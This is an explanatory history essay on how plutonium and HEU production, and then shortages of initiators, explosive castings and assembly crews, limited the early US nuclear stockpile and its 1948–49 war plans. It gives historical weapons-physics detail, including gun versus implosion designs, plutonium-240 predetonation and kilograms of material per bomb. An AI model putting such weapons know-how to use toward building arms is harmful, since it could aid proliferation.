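# Fissile material output as the limit on nuclear stockpile growth after a first test

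## How reactors and enrichment plants set the number of bombs

Nuclear weapons draw their energy from an explosive chain reaction in fissile material, which in practice means plutonium-239 or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Neither exists in nature in usable form, so a state has to make plutonium in reactors and HEU in enrichment plants, and their output limits the number of bombs it can build. The United States tested the first nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, near the end of the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme. How many more bombs it could build, and how soon, then depended heavily on its reactors and enrichment plants.

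A tested device shows that a design works, but it can be a laboratory assembly that no aircraft could carry. A state's stockpile is the bombs it holds, including those it stores as separate parts. Its force is the share of the stockpile that crews can assemble, load and deliver to a target.

The *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent arms-control experts, calls the difficulty of producing fissile material the main technical barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons. That judgement is about acquiring weapons at all. Material may not also determine the size of an arsenal in a given year, since a state can hold plutonium it has not yet made into bombs, or bombs it lacks the crews to assemble.

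### Fission and the two types of bomb

When the nucleus of a fissile atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits in two and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In a small piece of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is the critical mass. In an amount well above the critical mass, the number of neutrons can double about 80 times in a millionth of a second, enough to split a kilogram of material and release as much energy as 18,000 tons of high explosive.

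A bomb has to keep its fissile material below the critical mass until detonation, then take it well above before the heat of the reaction blows it apart. The gun-type design uses an explosive charge to fire one piece of HEU down a barrel into another. The implosion design surrounds a ball of fissile material with chemical explosives that squeeze it from all sides. Compression brings the nuclei closer together, so fewer neutrons escape, and doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

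HEU works in either a gun or an implosion design, but plutonium needs implosion. Plutonium from a reactor always contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. A gun brings the pieces together slowly enough that a stray neutron could start the reaction too early, which would cut the yield about a thousandfold. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes implosion as exceptionally difficult to develop. He suspects that the Americans would have dropped plutonium altogether if they had understood the plutonium-240 problem earlier.

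The gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima used about ten times as much material as the implosion bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) gives the amounts as 64 kg of uranium, enriched to about 80 percent U-235, for the Hiroshima bomb and 6.2 kg of plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Only about one kilogram fissioned in each. The rest was needed to make the reaction possible, which left later designers considerable room to use less.

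### Making plutonium

The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* describes how plutonium was made at the Hanford site in Washington state, which had the first three large production reactors (reactors run to make plutonium, not electricity). Each was a block of graphite about 11 metres high and wide and 8.5 metres deep, with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it. Workers filled the tubes with more than 60,000 slugs, short rods of uranium metal in aluminium cans.

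U-235 atoms in the slugs split and release neutrons, which the graphite slows down. Some of these neutrons split more U-235 and keep the reaction going. Others enter atoms of U-238, the isotope that makes up over 99 percent of natural uranium, and turn them into uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Every four to six weeks workers pushed 10 to 20 percent of the slugs out of the back of the reactor into a pool of water, so a slug spent between five months and just over a year inside.

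The slugs came out so hot and radioactive that they had to sit under water for another two to three months. Trains then carried them in shielded casks to a separation plant, where operators dissolved them and extracted the plutonium in more than a dozen chemical steps. Each pound of plutonium required about 4,000 pounds of uranium. According to the National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium*, engineers designed T Plant, the first of these separation plants, to recover about 250 grams of plutonium a day from a ton of uranium.

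Operators can speed up this sequence only to a limited extent. Leaving the slugs in the reactor longer yields more plutonium per ton of uranium, but also more plutonium-240. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, a memo to the Army's chief of staff, General Leslie Groves (1945), head of the Manhattan Project, warned that a higher production rate at Hanford would create more of an undesirable isotope and could make the blast smaller, though it would still equal thousands of tons of explosive.

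The amount of heat a plutonium plant must remove determines its size. Making one gram of plutonium a day requires removing 500 to 1,500 kilowatts of heat, according to the physicist Henry Smyth in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the US government released in August 1945. The designers had to plan for many thousands of kilowatts based on an experimental reactor that ran at 0.2 kilowatts. They needed as much water for cooling as a fair-sized city uses, thick shielding around the reactor, and durable parts, because nobody could go inside the shield for repairs once the reactor had run. Operators also had to handle the uranium slugs by remote control for most of the separation process.

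Hanford's B Reactor took 16 months to build, from June 1943 to October 1944, even with the highest wartime priority, according to the Nuclear Museum. Other states have been slower. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, China began building its first production reactor at Jiuquan in 1960, started it up in October 1966 and did not reach its design power until mid-1975.

### Enriching uranium

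Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent U-235. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20 percent, and most bombs need about 80 percent or more. U-235 and U-238, the main isotope in natural uranium, behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their difference in weight, which is about one percent.

Gaseous diffusion was the main American method of the 1940s and 1950s. Pumps push uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, against a barrier full of tiny holes. Molecules that contain U-235 are slightly lighter, move slightly faster and get through slightly more often. Smyth worked out how small the gain is. One pass through a barrier raises the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by a factor of 1.0043 at best, while going from natural uranium to 90 percent U-235 requires a factor of about 1,260. If every stage achieved the ideal gain, the number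 of stages *n* would have to satisfy

1.0043ⁿ = 1,260

which gives about 1,660 stages in a row. Working plants need more, because the gain shrinks as more of the gas passes through the barrier, and in practice about half of it does. *Uranium Production and Utilization*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of its HEU, lists 5,104 stages for the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The process buildings had 210 acres of floor, and the plant's full power was 2,105 megawatts.

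A diffusion plant has to fill with uranium gas before it can deliver enriched uranium. Smyth called the material inside the plant the "hold-up" and warned that a plant with a large hold-up might need weeks or months after construction to reach steady operation. Centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas at high speed, have since replaced diffusion in new plants, but they came too late to supply the early American arsenal.

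Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material. By Ord's breakdown, Oak Ridge took 60 percent and Hanford 20 percent, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took 4 percent. About two thirds of the total went into building facilities and one third into running them. Ord cautions that such figures understate the difficulty of the scientific work, since first-rate physicists were scarce but cheap. Even so, a state that already has a proven design still faces most of the cost and most of the wait. France began its enrichment complex at Pierrelatte in 1960 and produced its first HEU there in 1967.

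### The stockpile equation

A simple account connects the output of these plants with the number of bombs:

**N = (P − T − H) / m**

Here P is the cumulative output of fissile material, T the amount used up in tests, H the amount held up in processing, and m the amount in one bomb. N is the number of bombs the remaining material could make, measured in bomb-equivalents, and is a ceiling on the number of finished bombs. According to an estimate cited by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, North Korea may have had enough material for 40 to 50 weapons in 2021 but have assembled only 10 to 20.

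The stages that H covers depend on where the count of P begins. If P includes plutonium from the moment the slugs leave the reactor, H must cover the cooling pools, the separation plant, the trucks and the workshop that casts the metal. H is much smaller if P includes only separated plutonium. Wellerstein compared wartime figures for separated plutonium at Hanford with receipts at Los Alamos and found a lag of about ten days. Permanent losses, such as plutonium that ends up in waste tanks, reduce the total in either case.

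A state's stock of fissile material is what it has made or acquired minus what it has used, lost or otherwise removed. The US Department of Energy reported that the country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium by September 1994 and removed 12.0 tonnes, which left 99.5 tonnes after rounding. Where a state publishes no figures, outsiders have to estimate them. For China, the International Panel on Fissile Materials starts from about 15 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, subtracts 0.75 tonnes for tests and 0.09 tonnes for processing losses, and arrives at about 14 tonnes, give or take 3. The margin of error is more than three times as large as tests and losses together. In an old and large programme, production is far larger than either. In the first years after a first test, when a state may have material for only a handful of bombs, one more test uses a noticeable share of the stock.

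N can grow through a larger P or a smaller m, and the two work on different timescales. A new reactor takes years to build and adds material only from the day it starts. A more economical design applies to everything the state has ever produced, because workers can melt down old cores (the pieces of fissile material at the centre of the bombs) and cast new ones. The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives these estimates of m:

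| Design | Plutonium per bomb | HEU per bomb |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation gun-type | unsuitable | 50–60 kg |
| First-generation implosion | 5–6 kg | 15–18 kg |
| Second-generation implosion | 4–5 kg | 12 kg |

Moving HEU from gun-type bombs to implosion bombs therefore yields about three times as many weapons from the same metal. A state can also combine HEU and plutonium in one composite core, which stretches a scarce supply of plutonium. But a new design may need tests, which raise T, and it can interrupt production. In July 1945 Groves expected that using both materials in one bomb would slightly increase the number available by mid-October. He held back because new designs can bring new difficulties, and because a later switch would initially delay production by ten days.

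### A worked example: three reactors of 250 megawatts

A reactor produces plutonium roughly in proportion to the heat it releases. In *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2011) divided the declared plutonium output of the first eight Hanford reactors by the heat they had released up to 1963. He got about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day (one megawatt of heat for one day). He also cites a separate calculation by Glaser that gives 0.87 grams. Both figures fall within the range that Smyth published in 1945, which works out at 0.7 to 2 grams.

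Designers rated each of the first three Hanford reactors at 250 megawatts, according to the Department of Energy. At full power, every day, the three together would make:

- 3 × 250 megawatts × 0.9 grams = 675 grams of plutonium a day
- 675 grams × 30 days = about 20 kg a month
- 20 kg ÷ 6.2 kg per bomb = about three bombs a month

That is roughly one Nagasaki-type bomb per reactor per month. According to Wellerstein's reconstruction, Hanford did reach 20 kg a month in October 1945, but its output had fallen to about half that a year later.

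The figure assumes that the reactors never stop and that all their spare neutrons go into plutonium. Using neutrons to make other products reduces plutonium output. The later American reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina averaged only 0.57 grams per megawatt-day, which von Hippel attributes mainly to their also producing tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of modern weapons. The calculation also assumes enough capacity to separate the plutonium. T Plant was designed to handle only 1/2.7 of the 675 grams produced each day. With too few separation plants, the slugs would collect in the pools, raising P and H together and leaving N unchanged.

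Over a full year the same three reactors would discharge about 246 kg, or nearly 40 bomb-equivalents. If two tests use 12 kg and three months' output, about 62 kg, is still on its way from the reactor to the finished core, then N = (246 − 12 − 62) / 6.2, which is 27 complete cores. If designers could reduce m to 4 kg, the same material would make 43. Reaching 43 with the old design would take about 50% more reactor power.

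### What else a bomb needs

A bomb needs other components besides its fissile core, and the scarcest component limits the number of usable bombs. Most implosion bombs of the 1940s depended on an initiator, a small source of neutrons at the centre of the core that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. It contained polonium-210, which has a half-life of about 138 days, compared with 24,000 years for plutonium-239. Because polonium decays so quickly, a constant supply of it can keep only a limited number of bombs ready, no matter how many plutonium cores accumulate over the decades.

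During the war, chemists working for the Monsanto company in Dayton, Ohio, purified enough polonium for the initiators then in production, according to the Department of Energy. The polonium, like the plutonium, came from reactors. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) names Hanford as the source of both, so trouble with the reactors there threatened cores and initiators at once. Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the American programme in 1947, refer to a "principle of parity between cores and initiators" and show that officials were looking for other reactors that could make initiator material in an emergency.

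An implosion bomb also needs explosive charges, shaped to send a shock wave into the core evenly from every side, and a trained crew to assemble it. American Diplomacy reports that in the first years after the war the American armed forces lacked the teams to assemble even the few bombs they had. Los Alamos was also short of skilled people. The Y-12 National Security Complex recounts that in 1946 the laboratory's staff had to prepare devices for a new series of tests and build up a stockpile at the same time, while many of their colleagues were leaving.

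The Nagasaki-type bomb required special aircraft because it was too bulky to fit easily into standard ones, and by the same account each drop damaged the aircraft. Modified bombers, crew training and the related logistics made up 4 percent of the wartime programme's cost in Ord's breakdown, about the same as Los Alamos. A state could buy all of this for far less than another reactor, but until it chose to, extra plutonium added nothing to the force.

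## The United States from the Trinity test to April 1947

Applying the stockpile equation to the early American arsenal requires output figures for Hanford and Oak Ridge. The government kept those figures secret for decades because a foreign analyst could have used them to estimate the number of bombs. The fullest public figures for 1944 to early 1947 come from Wellerstein, who worked them out in October 2025 from two graphs in the Manhattan District History, the secret official history that Groves had his staff write. By his figures, the United States had enough plutonium for about 40 bombs at the end of 1946, while the official stockpile count for that year is nine.

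### How Wellerstein reconstructed the output

The uranium graph, released on microfilm in 1977, was easy to read. It plots cumulative shipments from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos but counts only the U-235 in them, so it shows a little over 50 kg at the date of the Hiroshima bombing, although the bomb contained 64 kg of uranium. Wellerstein divided the U-235 by the enrichment level for each date to get the total weight of metal. It is unclear from the history whether those levels describe the latest batch or the average of everything shipped, but the difference is small. If the 95 percent for December 1946 applied only to the last batch and the average was 90 percent, the total would be 1,157 kg instead of 1,096 kg.

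The plutonium graph was harder. Censors had blanked it out in the version the Department of Energy released in 2014. Wellerstein found two copies from a 1991 release in a database of Hanford documents, both poor microfilm scans. The better one has two curves without legible labels. He measured their height in pixels and took the scale from similar graphs in the same file. He inferred that one curve shows the irradiated uranium that Hanford had processed and the other the kilograms of plutonium it had separated. Both curves only rise, as cumulative totals do, and the second lags the first by 30 to 50 days.

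He then checked the plutonium curve against two other records. A Hanford document lists shipments of 9.2, 8.6, 9.6 and 8.6 kg for the first four months of 1947, where the curve gives 9.8, 8.4, 8.6 and 6.2 kg. The curve is off by 0.2 to 2.4 kg in single months and is about 8 percent too low for the four-month total. A graph of plutonium receipts at Los Alamos in 1945 has almost the same slope as the curve, apart from the ten-day lag in delivery.

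One pixel on the scan corresponds to about 1.2 kg. That hardly matters for a cumulative total of 269 kg, but each monthly figure is the difference between two readings, so a figure of 10 kg could easily be wrong by 2 kg. The totals could still be wrong if Wellerstein misjudged the scale. A 10 percent error in the total for the end of 1946 would be 27 kg, or about four bombs, which is too little to affect the comparison with the stockpile.

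Wellerstein also converts his kilogram figures into Nagasaki-type bombs at 6.2 kg each, but a few of the bomb counts do not match the weights listed beside them. For January 1946 he lists 121.8 kg and 22.0 bombs, but 121.8 divided by 6.2 is 19.6. The bomb-equivalents below are therefore calculated from his kilogram figures.

### Output from July 1945 to the end of 1946

Los Alamos had received about 16 kg of plutonium by 18 July 1945, two days after the Trinity test. The test used about 6 kg, which left enough for the Nagasaki bomb and about 4 kg towards another. The uranium supply was even tighter. Total shipments from Oak Ridge reached 64.3 kg on 17 July, almost exactly the amount in the Hiroshima bomb, and Wellerstein estimates that a second bomb of that type would not have been ready until mid-September. The supply of fissile material therefore determined the schedule in the summer of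 1945, and the Army dropped each bomb within weeks of having enough material for it.

The plutonium separated at Hanford rose from 6.6 kg in July to 12.6 kg in August, 20.1 kg in October and a peak of 21.5 kg in November. The November output was slightly more than the 20 kg a month that three reactors should make at their design power, and was enough for three and a half bombs.

| End of month | Plutonium separated to date | Left after bombs and tests | Bomb-equivalents |
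|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | 33 kg | 21 kg | 3 |
| December 1945 | 102 kg | 90 kg | 15 |
| June 1946 | 199 kg | 187 kg | 30 |
| December 1946 | 269 kg | 245 kg | 40 |
| March 1947 | 296 kg | 272 kg | 44 |

The third column subtracts about 12 kg for the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs. From July 1946, it subtracts another 12 kg for Operation Crossroads, in which the armed forces exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Crossroads used slightly less plutonium than Hanford separated in July 1946.

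The Bikini tests took up more labour than material. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission's early years, the main burden fell on Sandia, the branch of Los Alamos near Albuquerque that handled bomb engineering. Its staff were supposed to test components and procure parts for the stockpile, but they did not really start on that work until 1947. The tests also taught the designers little. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, noted that Bikini had lacked the instruments needed for reliable scientific data.

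The supply of HEU grew faster and more steadily than that of plutonium. Oak Ridge had shipped 257 kg by the end of 1945 and 1,096 kg by the end of 1946, when it was shipping about 70 kg a month. Enrichment rose from about 90 percent to 95 percent over the same period. Subtracting the uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb leaves 1,032 kg, enough for 16 more bombs of that type. Oak Ridge had produced four times as much metal as Hanford, but with the only uranium bomb design available, that metal would have made fewer than half as many weapons.

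### Why Hanford's output fell

Hanford separated about 16 kg of plutonium a month in the first half of 1946 but just under 10 kg a month from September to November, mainly because of problems with its three reactors. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, an account of the years after the war, long operation had made the graphite blocks expand and bend the aluminium tubes that held the uranium slugs and carried the cooling water. Nobody had run such reactors for long before, and engineers feared that the swelling would continue until none of the three could operate.

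The most urgent concern was polonium for the bombs' initiators. Polonium decays so fast that a complete stoppage at Hanford could have made the existing bombs useless within months. In March 1946 the Army put B Reactor on standby and reduced the power of the other two, D and F, to make them last. The Hanford Site dates the shutdown to the end of 1946 and attributes it to the end of B Reactor's mission. Hewlett and Duncan and the Department of Energy date it to early 1946, which fits the output figures better because production had already halved by September.

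The shutdown explains only part of the decline. Output had already dropped to 15.9 kg in December 1945 and 14.8 kg in February 1946, before B Reactor stopped. Slugs had to cool for two or three months before separation, so the March cuts could hardly have affected the plutonium figures before June. The later fall to 13 kg in July and 10 kg in September is consistent with those cuts. The earlier dip must have a cause dating from the autumn of 1945, and Wellerstein attributes the uneven output of these years to reactor problems in general.

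If Hanford had kept separating 20 kg of plutonium a month throughout 1946, it would have separated 342 kg by the end of the year instead of 269 kg. The difference is enough for about 12 bombs. The Army accepted a loss of this kind to keep making initiators, which would have made little sense if plutonium had been the scarcest part of the bomb.

### The request for 123 to 466 bombs

Military planners had asked for far more bombs than Hanford could supply even at its peak. On 15 September 1945 General Lauris Norstad, of the Army Air Forces headquarters, sent Groves a study of how many atomic bombs the country should hold ready for the first day of a war. The study took the Soviet Union as the enemy and listed 66 strategically important cities, 15 of them as first priorities. It allowed three bombs for most of the 15 and fewer for the smaller ones, a total of 39. Destroying all 66 cities would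 take 204. The study then added 20 bombs to each total, ten for enemy bases that might threaten the United States and ten for cutting routes to the battlefield, such as the Suez Canal.

They then allowed for failure. They assumed that the enemy would stop 35 percent of the bombers and that about three quarters of the bombs dropped would fall close enough to the target, so that 48 percent of all bombs sent would be effective:

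- minimum: (39 + 10 + 10) / 0.48 = 123 bombs
- optimum: (204 + 10 + 10) / 0.48 = 466 bombs

Groves (1945), in *Atomic Bomb Production*, called the number excessive. The study assumed that one bomb destroyed four square miles, and he thought the figure should be at least twice that. He added that an attacker could end a city's usefulness without leveling it completely, as Hiroshima had shown. He did not object on grounds of production, although he had a strong case. At 6.2 kg each, 123 bombs would need 763 kg of plutonium and 466 bombs about 2.9 tonnes. Hanford would have taken three years to make the smaller amount at its November 1945 rate and more than six years at its autumn 1946 rate. The larger amount would have taken 11 years at the first rate and 24 years at the second. At the end of August 1945, Los Alamos had enough plutonium left for two bombs.

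Material was plainly too scarce to meet this request. All the plutonium and HEU on hand at the turn of 1947 would have made about 56 bombs, less than half the minimum of 123. However, nobody had ordered those 123 bombs. Norstad described the study as a working-level paper, and the study noted that the atomic bomb had no approved production programme. It also advised against relying heavily on the existing model, because improvements were expected to make it obsolete.

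### The report to Truman

The Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by David Lilienthal, took over the programme in January 1947. The commissioners treated the number of bombs as too secret to write down. In February one of them, the physicist Robert Bacher, recited the figures to the General Advisory Committee, the Commission's scientific advisers, after the staff had left the room and those present had closed their notebooks. Lilienthal had agreed to give the figures only to within 20 percent.

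On 3 April Lilienthal and his colleagues took a short report to President Truman. It had a blank for the number of bombs with all their necessary parts, and Lilienthal told him the number aloud. Hewlett and Duncan describe the shock on Truman's face. Truman then read, "None of these bombs is assembled." The civilian teams that used to assemble the bombs had broken up, and the soldiers who were to replace them had not finished training.

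Historians have since put the number of bombs at about seven. Seven bombs of the Nagasaki type contain 43 kg of plutonium, about a sixth of what the country had left in March 1947. The rest of the report dealt with the causes. It said that the Commission had dangerously few of certain critical parts, needed to test its weapons and lacked a design that used U-235 efficiently. It also warned about the condition of the Hanford reactors, waste in plutonium separation and a shortage of raw uranium.

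### Two series of stockpile counts

There are two sets of figures for the early stockpile, and by 1948 one is more than twice the other. The lower, official set appears in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, which also lists how many bombs the country built and retired each year. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, dates the release to 1993, though the department noted that the totals for 1945 to 1948 were already public. The historian David Rosenberg had published on them in 1982.

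The higher set appears in the tallies of the nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen and in standard reference works. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives the same numbers without explaining how they relate to the official ones. Simple arithmetic connects the two. In each year the higher figure is the average of the official counts for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary:

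| Year | Official count | Higher series | Average of official counts, this year and next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 31.5 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 234.5 |

The match holds for every year up to 1960, so it is not a coincidence. Most likely, the two series use different dates. The American fiscal year then ended on 30 June, and someone who read the official figures as mid-year counts would average two neighbouring ones to estimate the December stockpile. If so, the two series describe the same stockpile six months apart, and they differ most when it is growing fastest.

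The averaging assumes steady growth between counts, which is a guess. It also fails for 1945, because the United States had not yet tested a bomb on 30 June of that year. The official figure of two must therefore date from later, and the figure of six has no basis. The official series is the better guide because it rests on government records and includes yearly production figures that add up. Later sections use it for American stockpile counts.

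The official stockpile counts are 9 bombs for 1946 and 13 for 1947, but only about seven bombs had all their parts in April 1947. If these figures are right, the official counts include some incomplete bombs. The two bombs exploded at Bikini seem never to have been counted, since the official totals for 1945 to 1947 rise by exactly the number of bombs built, with no deduction for tests.

### What held the number down

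Before the full official figures came out, Norris, Cochran and Arkin blamed the slow early growth of the stockpile on scarce materials and laborious production methods. They thought the stockpile had reached 700 bombs by 1950, but the official count is 299. For 1946 and early 1947, the production methods explain much more than the materials do. In March 1947 there was enough plutonium for 44 bombs, but only seven bombs had all their parts.

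Some of the plutonium was still in process. Los Alamos did the final purification of the metal in temporary buildings that officials considered inadequate, so a backlog there is likely. But at the output of early 1947, the ten days between separation at Hanford and arrival at Los Alamos accounted for only about 3 kg. Even three months' output in process would have been less than 30 kg, enough for about five bombs, which would leave the plutonium for more than 30 other bombs unexplained.

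The shortage of other parts better explains the small stockpile. On 12 April 1947 General James McCormack, who ran the Commission's weapons division, judged that the two most critical items were initiators and the high-explosive castings that compress the core. Both came from makeshift facilities that had been good enough for a handful of wartime bombs.

The Commission still relied on Monsanto's wartime laboratory in Dayton for initiators, and the laboratory had to replace decayed units as well as supply new bombs. The Commission was building a new underground plant at Miamisburg, Ohio, and in late March it approved double shifts for the construction workers. Until the plant opened, Los Alamos had to provide part of the supply, which took resources away from its research.

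The castings were in a worse state. The Army had moved this work from Los Alamos to a Navy test station at Inyokern, California, which had never been set up for regular production, and it took months of failures to make acceptable castings. Groves had approved an extension in October 1946, but construction had not begun six months later, and McCormack expected no additional output before April 1948. Technicians first assembled a set of the new charges successfully on 25 April 1947, three weeks after Truman read the report. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the country could expect from that date to have ready weapons soon.

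Skilled staff were also scarce. Most of the well-known scientists had left Los Alamos in 1945, and Hewlett and Duncan call the laboratory of early 1947 a shell of its wartime self. Groves disputed part of this, telling the Commission that the Army's battalion at Sandia had been ready to assemble the explosive charges since 15 December 1946. That may well be true, but the battalion could do little while Inyokern was failing to deliver good castings. A shortage of assembly crews affects how quickly a state can use its bombs, but it does not explain why only seven bombs had a full set of parts.

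The castings do not explain everything either, because the gun-type bomb does not need them. In 1946 the Army concluded that Los Alamos had at least temporarily lost the ability to keep implosion bombs ready for war. According to the Department of Energy, the Army therefore authorised concentrated production of the Hiroshima type as a stopgap. By the end of the year it had enough HEU for 16 of these bombs. The official count for 1946 is nine bombs of all types, so the Army built fewer gun-type bombs than its HEU allowed.

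One reason may be that the gun-type bomb wasted HEU and better designs were expected soon. Composite cores would also reduce the plutonium needed for each bomb. Wellerstein cites the weapons historian Chuck Hansen, who thought that the composite cores the United States tested in 1948 contained 2 to 2.5 kg of plutonium and about as much uranium. With cores of that kind, the plutonium available in March 1947 would have been enough for 109 to 136 bombs instead of 44, and there was enough HEU to match. Reactor scientists also wanted HEU. Walter Zinn, who directed the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, estimated that the six reactors then under development would need 280 kg of U-235, more than a quarter of what Oak Ridge had shipped by the end of 1946.

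The prospect of better designs gave officials a reason not to hurry, but it did not force them to wait, since workers could always melt down an old core and recast it. This prospect helps explain why nobody pressed for more bombs in 1946. It had less to do with the shortage of initiators and castings that McCormack faced in April 1947, so it explains much less about why Lilienthal could count only about seven complete bombs.

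All of this stemmed from the programme's low priority. Groves expected to hand the programme to a civilian agency soon after the war, and at first he tried only to keep the plants sound, finish construction already under way and retain staff. He changed course in early 1946, when he saw that the handover would take longer. The laboratories had too little direction for much of the period. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos and now chairman of the General Advisory Committee, concluded in February 1947 that there had been no real exploration of new weapons in 17 months. The missing parts were therefore partly a matter of choice. An explosives plant or an initiator plant was a much smaller project than Hanford, and the government could have started both in 1945 if it had been in a hurry.

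The evidence suggests that material stopped being the immediate limit in the last months of 1945. By December Hanford had separated enough plutonium for about 15 bombs beyond those already used, but the official count for the year is two. In April 1947 a reliable supply of castings and initiators could have added dozens of complete bombs, while another reactor would have added none. Official production figures support this, since the country built 4 bombs in 1947 and 43 in 1948, before any new reactor could have contributed. Even with the old 6.2 kg cores, 43 bombs would have needed 267 kg of plutonium, slightly less than the country already had in March 1947.

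Officials nevertheless spent much of that spring on the supply of material, because they were planning for a much larger stockpile. The Commission expected 3,125 tons of uranium oxide in the year to April 1948, most of it from a single mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. Miners there were about to exhaust most of the ore down to 150 metres, and might have to stop for a year to sink a new shaft. Under an agreement of July 1946, Britain had taken half of the ore delivered in the last nine months of that year. Hanford's separation plants also wasted uranium, since they recovered only the plutonium from the fuel slugs and sent the uranium to waste tanks. The General Advisory Committee's first priority was to revive weapons work at Los Alamos, and its second was Redox, a new process that would recover the uranium as well. New reactors ranked just below Redox. They would take at least two years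 to build, and the Commission was not sure that the existing ones would last that long.

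## What American war plans of 1948 and 1949 could do with the bombs on hand

The official count of American bombs rose from 13 in 1947 to 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In 1948 and 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved three plans, Halfmoon, Trojan and Offtackle, for a war with the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was far larger than the forces facing it, and American planners expected to lose most of Western Europe early in the war. They relied on atomic bombs to weaken the Soviet economy while the United States mobilised.

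### The bombs and cities in each plan

All three were emergency plans, meant for a war that might begin within months, so planners could not count on many more bombs than already existed. By contrast, *The Early War Plans*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the first joint plan, from 1946, provided for 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, far more than the stockpile held.

| Plan | Date | Bombs | Target cities | Official stockpile count |
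|---|---|---|---|---|
| First joint plan | 1946 | 196 | 20 | 9 (1946) |
| Halfmoon | May 1948 | 50 | 20 | 50 (1948) |
| Trojan | January 1949 | 133 | 70 | 50 (1948), 170 (1949) |
| Offtackle | December 1949 | 292 | 123 | 170 (1949), 299 (1950) |

The figures of 50 bombs and 20 cities come from Harrow, the Air Force plan supporting Halfmoon, as the historian David Rosenberg describes it. Halfmoon itself had no list of targets. Harrow would have used up the entire official stockpile. Bombers were to start the attack within 15 days of war breaking out, flying from Britain, Okinawa and the Suez area. Meanwhile, the occupation troops in Germany would fall back to the Rhine and then to French and Italian ports. The Joint Chiefs recognised that leaving Western Europe undefended was a major flaw, but they had no forces to correct it.

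Trojan extended the bombing to industry in 70 cities, with eight bombs for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. It called for a first strike of 20 to 25 bombs within nine days of the start of the war. The Joint Chiefs concluded that the existing stockpile plus two months' production would be enough. Whether they were right depends on when in the year the official counts were made. If the counts of 50 bombs for 1948 and 170 for 1949 are mid-year figures and the stockpile grew steadily, the United States had about 120 bombs in late January 1949 and would have had 140 two months later.

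However, Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the stockpile at 56 in January 1949, which suggests that the official figure of 50 dates from the end of 1948. In that case, production averaged ten bombs a month in 1949. Two months' output would have brought the stockpile to about 76, little more than half of the 133 bombs Trojan required, and it would not have reached 133 until September.

Offtackle required 292 atomic bombs and 17,610 tons of conventional bombs in the first three months. It also had a new aim, to slow the Soviet advance into Western Europe. At the 1950 production rate of about 11 bombs a month, a stockpile of 170 would have grown to about 200 in three months, about 90 too few. If the official counts are mid-year figures, the shortfall was about 25. The supply of bombs therefore limited Offtackle when the Joint Chiefs approved it, although by the official count for 1950 the stockpile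 was large enough for the plan.

The number of bombs per city changed little, at 2.5 in Harrow, 1.9 in Trojan and 2.4 in Offtackle. Planners added cities as bombs became available, so a plan that matched the stockpile did not prove that the stockpile was large enough to win a war.

### Readiness during the Berlin blockade

In June 1948, a month after the Joint Chiefs approved Halfmoon, the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes to West Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. The historian Ken Young, in *No Blank Cheque* (2007), calls these aircraft only supposedly "atomic capable", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* describes them as non-nuclear.

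Before a B-29 could carry an atomic bomb, mechanics had to install a frame and hook for the four-ton weapon and wire the bomb bay for its fuses and monitoring equipment. The Air Force had 46 of these aircraft at the end of the war, but only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. According to Rosenberg, the Air Force had only about 30 in 1948, all with the 509th Bomb Group at Roswell, New Mexico. Harrow required 50 bombs, so aircraft would have had to fly more than once, and some would have been shot down on the first mission.

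Assembly was slow as well. Rosenberg reports that 39 men needed more than 48 hours to assemble a Nagasaki-type bomb. By January 1949 there were six assembly teams, according to the military-history website Weapons and Warfare. If each team built one bomb at a time, six teams would have needed at least eight days for 24 bombs, which just fits Trojan's deadline for the first strike. All 133 bombs would have taken more than six weeks, but the bomber crews planned to drop them within about 30 days. Unless the teams worked faster or newer bombs were easier to assemble, the shortage of teams would have delayed Trojan even with a full stockpile.

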